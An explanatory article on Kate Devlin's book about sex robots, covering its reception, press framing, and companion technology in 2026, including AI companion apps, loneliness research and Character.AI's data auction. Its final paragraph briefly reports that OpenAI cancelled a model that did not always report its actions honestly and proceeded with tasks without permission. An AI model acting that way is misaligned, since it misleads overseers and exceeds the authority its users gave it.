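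The reader is right that feminism is central. Almost all the machines are modelled on women, and the dispute that led to the book was between two feminists. The book could still be heavy-handed, but other reviewers saw little sign of that. In an extract on Blue Cypress Books' page, Harper's Magazine's reviewer recommends Devlin's "calmer, more evidence-based middle path" because others had been so polemical. Lamb found her feminism "refreshingly well-informed and empathetic". One NetGalley reader did call the author "very feminist" and "opinionated", but meant it as praise. Wolverton's description may fit some passages, such as the one on *Blade Runner*, but not the book as a whole.

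Döring and colleagues raise an objection similar to his doubt about the word "solely", though they aim it at critics of sex dolls in general. They argue that dolls are embodied fantasies, and that fantasies are usually exaggerated and unrealistic. They therefore call it "trivial" to point out that a doll looks like a sexual cliché, and ask whether critics would also like to set ethical sizes for dildos. This is a problem for Devlin's complaint that designers rely on a stereotype, because customers may be paying for the stereotype. But Döring and colleagues also want a more varied market, with women, older people and disabled people involved in the designs, and Devlin wants much the same.

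Wolverton wondered in the review what Isaac Asimov would have made of sex robots, and mentioned that Devlin saw "unconscious bias" in his robot characters. Several commenters pointed out that Asimov had already written about the subject. In his 1951 story "Satisfaction Guaranteed", a company tests a handsome household robot on an employee's insecure wife. The robot's programming requires it to protect her from harm, including feeling inadequate, so it makes a pass at her where her snobbish friends can see. She falls in love with it. The story would suit Devlin's argument well, since the person who falls in love is a woman and the robot feels nothing for her.

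### How the press used Devlin

Devlin wanted people to stop picturing a humanoid when they thought about intimate machines, but journalists kept associating her with humanoid robots. An online news outlet covered one of her conference talks under the headline "Sex robots could be used in old people's homes, says expert", and captioned a photograph of a sex robot with her name and credentials. Devlin writes in the book that she is "strangely delighted by this", in a passage that Undark quotes. The organisers of re:publica, a digital-culture conference in Berlin, retold the story in 2019 to introduce her as "the face of sex robots". According to the author biography on the bookseller Abbey's site, she had also achieved "the ultimate accolade of being misquoted in the Daily Mail".

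The care-home headline was partly right, because Devlin does want sex technology in care homes. But she told Hot Press that the term "sex robots" made people think of "the curvy blonde", and that she had in mind more abstract devices that surround or touch the body.

Other editors framed her work as a threat or a cure. The BBC's science magazine called its podcast with her *Should we be worried about sex robots?* Interview Magazine asked in its headline whether sex robots would cure the "incel" phenomenon, and she answered, "I definitely don't think robots are going to solve that." Hot Press introduced its interview with the prospect of a machine becoming sentient, which she described as "really unlikely". The Genetic Literacy Project republished Undark's review, "The Brave New World of Sex Robots", as *Sex robots create a lot of questions, including this one* (Wolverton, 2019). The rest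 of the new headline was about whether sex with a robot counts as cheating, which Wolverton had mentioned once, in brackets.

Even some friendly reviewers missed Devlin's point that sex robots were primitive. Doran wrote in New York Journal of Books that readers could already get many "lifelike mechanical sex partners" online, and suggested searching for "sex robots for sale 2019". Kirkus's reviewer described the market as "lucrative", whereas Devlin had seen little money in it. Capossere was more careful, and put "robots" in quotation marks because Devlin had warned that no fully working ones existed.

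Devlin and her publisher share some of the responsibility for the press's focus on sex robots. Her working title and Bloomsbury's blurb both advertised them. She told the Evening Standard, in remarks that King's College London repeated, that "the book is not just about sex", but sex robots attracted readers. One NetGalley reviewer downloaded the book because of them and learned about halfway through that they "aren't really a thing yet". Devlin also used the term for devices that few people would call robots. She told This Is Hell! that designers should rethink the whole field and ask how technology could bring pleasure and intimacy, and then called this "the exciting future of sex robots". Her use of the term made a doll an understandable choice of illustration.

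The coverage of Devlin fits a wider pattern. In a 2019 study summarised by Döring and colleagues, Döring and Poeschl analysed 370 fictional and 340 non-fictional portrayals of intimate relationships between humans and robots. The human was typically a man who had trouble with human relationships, and the robot was typically a humanoid female. Factual media focused more on sex, while fiction gave more attention to emotions and living together, and so to companionship, Devlin's main interest.

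### How scholars have used the book

Reviews in specialist academic journals are hard to find, and the evidence that scholars have used the book comes mainly from citations. Döring and colleagues count it as one of only three monographs devoted exclusively to sex robots, alongside Levy's and a 2017 book by Lee, *Sex Robots: The Future of Desire*, though AIPT's reviewer thought it strayed too far from robots.

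In August 2019, Google Scholar listed 7 citations of *Turned On*, 531 of Levy's book, 77 of Richardson's paper on prostitution and sex robots, and 13 of Devlin's 2015 article in The Conversation. Levy's book was published eleven years before *Turned On*, which had been out for ten months, so the gap between the two books doesn't indicate their relative merits.

Döring and colleagues cite Devlin's book, with four other works, for the position that sex robots are not inherently sexist because other designs are possible. The citation is fair, and Devlin made the same argument in reply to Richardson in 2015. But when Döring and colleagues discuss robots that deliberately do not look human, they credit Danaher with the idea of synthetic animals and Hall with "fantasy hardware", and do not mention Devlin. None of her publications are among the four they classify as mainly about design.

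This may be partly because they define a sex robot as human-like, full-body and anatomically correct, which excludes the designs Devlin proposed. *Artificial women*, an academic book from Indiana University Press, lists *Turned On* in its bibliography along with Devlin and Locatelli's *Guys and Dolls*.

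## How the book's expectations compare with companion technology in 2026

Devlin's clearest forecasts come from interviews she gave when *Turned On* was published. She expected humanoid sex robots to stay rare, and thought soft, wearable devices and AI companions had better prospects.

### Humanoid robots

In Dazed's *Forget creepy robots*, Devlin doubted that human-like sex robots would become mainstream "in the near future". She cited the lack of corporate backing and the difficulty of building a robot that moves and responds like a person.

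RealDoll, the best known of those workshops, is still working on much the same machine as Harmony, a doll with a head that talks, blinks and turns. According to SEXTECHGUIDE's *RealDoll's New AI Sex Robots Have Memory and Boundaries* (2026), twelve owners are testing the new generation, which the company expects to sell for $21,000 to $24,000. Harmony cost at least $14,000 in 2018.

The software has changed more. The doll's character will remember the owner and also appear in an app. Owners who already have a relationship with a chatbot will be able to load its personality into the doll, so the body is becoming an accessory for an existing companion.

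Somnia Lab, a newer company based in Hong Kong that builds its robot in Shenzhen, has announced a humanoid called Model L for 2027. It is using motion capture of human performers to teach the robot more than 100 sexual positions, though the cheapest version will come with four. When SEXTECHGUIDE examined the website in September for *Somnia Lab Sex Robot Model L* (2026), the pre-order button did not work and most of the pictures looked like computer renderings. Model L will not walk. Somnia Lab says that walking adds weight, noise, power draw and cost. Devlin gave similar reasons for abandoning the human shape altogether.

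Neither machine was on general sale by late autumn 2026. Other sex robots are, and according to SEXTECHGUIDE, little in Model L's specification sets it apart from them. The size of the market is unknown because sales figures are hard to find, but twelve testers and a non-working pre-order button are not signs of a mass market. Devlin's forecast has held up so far, though one of her reasons for it is weaker now that Somnia Lab has raised $10 million from private investors and RealDoll belongs to a group that also makes commercial humanoid robots.

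The designs have hardly moved in the direction Devlin wanted. All of Model L's launch characters are female. RealDoll appointed a woman, Sue Ennis, to run the brand in March 2026, and she makes a complaint that Devlin might have made: "There's a plethora of hetero males who are deciding what gets built." Some of the new RealDolls will give their owners spoken lessons about consent.

### Wearables and connected toys

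Devlin told Dazed magazine that her "hope" was that designers would move away from human-like robots, and that she saw more scope for responsive materials and soft robotics. She also thought that devices controlled by gesture, voice or muscle movement would suit more kinds of bodies. Dazed's headline called wearable technology "the future of sex", which was stronger than anything she said.

There is little evidence that smart fabrics for sex have found a market. RealDoll and Somnia Lab are still building machines shaped like women, and RealDoll's other products in development are handheld toys. A few companies can't represent the whole industry, but the sex duvet still seems to be only an idea.

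Devlin made a safer prediction when she told Interview Magazine to expect more internet-connected toys. RealDoll's handheld devices will share a memory with the doll and the app, so the same character can be used on all three. An owner could combine a toy with a voice and do without the doll, much as Devlin had suggested to Barker.

### Companions without bodies

Devlin's other forecast to Interview Magazine, "AI companions that we can talk dirty to if we want", came true on a large scale. Singapore Management University reports that the companion app Replika claims more than 42 million users, and that Character.AI, where people talk to invented characters, has about 20 million a month, more than half of them under 24. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) put the total number of users in the hundreds of millions, counting services such as Snapchat's My AI. Companies' totals can include people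 who signed up once and left, so they overstate regular use.

Chatbots for relationships had existed for decades, but Devlin explained in Byline Times' *There's a Value in What We Produce Because We Feel* that conversations with the older ones would "fall over really quickly" because the software lost track of the context. A large language model writes its reply a word or part of a word at a time, predicting each from the text so far. Its transformer design lets each prediction take into account all the earlier parts of the conversation, up to some limit, so a reply can refer to something the user mentioned an hour before.

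A developer can make a companion by putting a description of a character at the start of the text, and the model continues the conversation as that character. The app can also save facts about the user and add them to later conversations. This is cheap because it needs no motors or silicone. Scientific American gives typical fees of $10 to $20 a month for extra features, and a new RealDoll costs about as much as ninety years of fees at the higher rate.

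Devlin correctly anticipated AI companions, but gave no sign of expecting them to have tens of millions of users within a few years. She told Dazed that they seemed "much more realistic than robot ones", and when Interview Magazine asked about the near future, she mentioned them briefly, after connected toys. Google researchers published the transformer in 2017, while she was writing the book, but the public had nothing like ChatGPT until November 2022.

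The fluency of the new chatbots has also complicated Devlin's view that users know they are dealing with a machine. She told Byline Times that people now say to her, "I know it's not real, but my one is real", which she had never seen before. These users have not exactly been deceived, but what they say fits poorly with her earlier assurance that no deception was going on.

The users also differ from the men for whom companies designed the robots of 2018. *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI. Women made up 46.2 per cent, men 48.5 per cent and non-binary people 5.1 per cent. Nearly 60 per cent of respondents were in a romantic relationship. The respondents were volunteers from an online research panel, so the percentages may not hold for all users, but women are clearly a large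 part of the audience.

Tait (2026) interviewed Vera, a 44-year-old in Massachusetts, for *We interviewed AI girlfriends. Here's what they said about their partners*. Vera began by asking the general-purpose chatbot Claude about the calories in her dogs' food. She now has a romantic relationship with a version of it called Theodore, and is also married to a man who works a lot. "I didn't go in to set up an AI companion," she says. The 2018 debate was about products that people would buy for sex or company, and hardly anyone was thinking about relationships with software that people had started using for something else.

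Devlin told Interview Magazine that if robots ever did replace human partners, it would be "centuries into the future". The Chinese government seems more concerned. In July 2026 it introduced rules against emotional dependence on chatbots, partly because it worries about the birth rate, according to *China Is Cracking Down on AI Companions* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment, imagined a future in which 15 million Chinese women call a chatbot their partner and have no children. The rules also ban minors from relationships with AI, but they don't seem to cover sex robots.

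Companies have been less sure about offering erotic chat. In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would offer erotica to verified adults. When people objected, he replied that OpenAI was not the "moral police of the world" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn't the 'moral police of the world'*, 2025). OpenAI delayed the feature twice, then shelved it indefinitely in March 2026 after staff, advisers and investors pushed back, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026) reports that the company first wanted to research the effects of explicit chats and emotional attachment. In September the feature still had no launch date, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos*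 (2026).

Other services allow more. TechSpot contrasts ChatGPT with Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, which has a "Spicy" mode. Zhang and colleagues found romantic or intimate roleplay in 68 per cent of the Character.AI chat sessions that users gave them. But a company can remove such features overnight, which it can't do with a doll someone already owns. When Replika removed erotic roleplay, users reacted with grief, anger and a sense of loss, according to *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots*.

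### Do companions make people less lonely?

Devlin told Dazed that sex technology would enhance human relationships, not replace them, and that it could connect people over long distances. A toy that a distant partner controls does connect two people, but most of the new research is about chatbots, which may take the place of a human partner.

The study by Zhang and colleagues, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026, is among the most detailed. Participants had used Character.AI for more than a month and had talked to at least three characters. They answered six questions about aspects of their well-being, such as loneliness and life satisfaction, and 237 of them also donated their chats, which contained 464,687 messages.

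Only 11.8 per cent said that companionship was their main reason for using chatbots, but 51 per cent described their favourite chatbot in words like "friend" or "romantic partner". Those who gave companionship as their main reason had lower well-being than other users, with a regression coefficient of −0.48 (95 per cent confidence interval −0.70 to −0.25), after the researchers adjusted for age, gender, relationship status and how intensively people used chatbots. The gap was smaller when the researchers identified companionship from users' descriptions (−0.32) or from the chats themselves (−0.27).

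In the survey, heavier chatbot use overall was associated with higher well-being. But the link between using chatbots mainly for companionship and low well-being was stronger among heavy users and people who confided more. These last two findings are less secure because they appeared only when the researchers grouped people by their stated main reason for using chatbots, which put about 130 people in the companionship group.

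People with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to use chatbots for companionship. The researchers found no sign that this use narrowed the gap in well-being between people with small and large social circles, as it should have if chatbots made up for missing friends.

Because the survey was taken only once, it cannot show whether chatbots make people unhappy or whether unhappy people look for company and confide more when they find it. The researchers acknowledge both possibilities. The survey also missed anyone who had already stopped using Character.AI, whether because it had made them miserable or because they had started a relationship. Diyi Yang, one of the researchers, made a stronger claim in Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds*, saying that in many cases people "actually feel more lonely engaging with AI".

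Studies that follow people over time are better evidence. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026) followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for twelve months. According to Hedrih's (2026) summary, its results suggest that loneliness leads people to chatbots and that chatbot companionship may then make them lonelier. However, something else, such as an illness or a divorce, could cause both the loneliness and the chatbot use.

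Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) deal with that problem in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, an experiment with 625 active ChatGPT users. They randomly assigned participants to give up AI assistants for either one day or fourteen. The fourteen-day group became slightly less lonely than the one-day group (a coefficient of −0.10), saw more people in person and spent more time socialising. The difference in loneliness remained two weeks after they went back to AI.

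Most of these people used ChatGPT for work and errands, not for company. Some said that without it they had asked other people for help. The effect is small, and participants knew which group they were in, which may have influenced their answers. Still, this is the most direct evidence against the idea that technology mostly connects people. The experiment did not concern romance, and it cannot show what would happen if Vera gave up Theodore.

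It is also unclear how deep these bonds go. A 2026 review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports*, led by Onour Impram and Attila Szabo, examined twelve studies of robots and chatbots. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) explains that the reviewers used a strict definition of attachment, in which people want to stay near someone or something, turn to it in distress, feel safe enough because of it to explore the world, and suffer when separated from it. Addiction, similarly, means losing control of a habit, letting it crowd out the rest of life, or carrying on despite harm.

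The twelve studies showed neither. In one, a survey of students who used Replika, 90 per cent reported loneliness and 90 per cent felt at least moderate social support from the chatbot, but that support could be comfort without attachment. Much of what Devlin calls attachment would also fail this test. The soldiers who held funerals for bomb-disposal robots, for example, showed distress at a loss, which is only one of the four signs.

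The researchers who conducted the review had lost the records of their original database search, so they had to reconstruct their selection of studies, and they do not present it as complete. Two of the twelve studies had not been peer reviewed. The lack of proof in these studies also does not mean that nobody is attached or addicted.

### Privacy and the sale of Character.AI

*Turned On* warned readers about toys that store intimate data and described a case in which an intruder obtained it. The largest privacy dispute over AI companions in 2026 is instead about a company that put the data up for sale itself.

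Former Google researchers founded Character.AI in 2021. Families sued it over the deaths of underage users, and it faced allegations that its chatbots drew children into sexual conversations and discussions of self-harm. In 2025 it barred under-18s from open-ended chats. Giella reports in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* that it filed for bankruptcy in Delaware in October 2026 and planned to auction its platform along with users' data.

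The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia asked the court to reject the plan. They said it covered more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. According to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026), which summarises their case, the data tied each chat to a user's profile and included the company's risk scores for users it had flagged. Some people had confided in characters posing as therapists or doctors. Constantin (2026) reports in *Character.AI 'promised users they would never sell' data, AGs say* that the attorneys general also said the company had promised never to sell users' data.

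Character.AI was due to auction chats from minors' accounts on 1 December. The opening bid of $10 million came from a company formed a day earlier, and the deal put no privacy limits on the buyer, according to Hong (2026), in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*.

Zhang and colleagues collected chats from the same platform. Among the conversations in which users disclosed the most, 60.8 per cent involved emotional distress and 18 per cent involved suicidal thoughts. Devlin was right to treat privacy as a main danger, and that danger has grown because people tell a fluent chatbot far more than a vibrator could record.

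Makers of sex robots have responded to privacy concerns to varying degrees. Ennis says RealDoll will keep conversations on the owner's device and see little beyond a count of physical interactions. Somnia Lab plans to put cameras in Model L's eyes and charge extra to store the video in the cloud.

### Devlin's view in 2026

Devlin remains relaxed about companions themselves. She told Byline Times in July 2026 that she sees nothing wrong with getting "genuine happiness" from one, and compared this to loving a fictional character. She said it becomes damaging if it harms people's daily lives. She called the suicides linked to chatbots "edge" cases, a tiny number compared with the many millions of users, but said nobody should dismiss them.

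The comparison is weaker than it sounds. Devlin said in the same interview that companies do not share their data with researchers, who have to rely on forums and users' own reports. If so, nobody outside the companies knows what share of users come to harm. Even a small share could be many people, since 1% of Character.AI's monthly users would be 200,000.

Her larger worry is the power of the handful of companies that control the technology. She argues that they build it into everyday software and switch it on by default, so people never really consent to it. In November, openDemocracy's *The Illusion of Neutral Technology* (2026) summarised her as saying that the most urgent threats are the environmental damage from data centres and the exploited labour in the supply chain, not superintelligent robots. She also fears that a few similar language models will make human knowledge more uniform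 and erase marginalised voices.

Devlin's current concerns about AI mostly extend her 2018 argument that the real threat was data collection and bias, not a takeover by machines. She is still concerned about bias and privacy, and has added labour, energy and corporate power. She still does not include a takeover among her concerns, and told Byline Times that the public story about superintelligence wiping out humanity had "moved on".

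The issue returned two months later, in September 2026, when Altman and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, joined other industry leaders in calling for slower AI development and stronger safety measures, according to The Irish Times' *ChatGPT maker OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). In *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*, Pearl (2026) writes that the model OpenAI scrapped did not always report its actions honestly and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. Pearl thought it had mostly just made mistakes. People who fear losing control of AI reply that the same faults could be catastrophic in a much more capable system, and that taking this risk seriously does not mean ignoring privacy or exploited workers.
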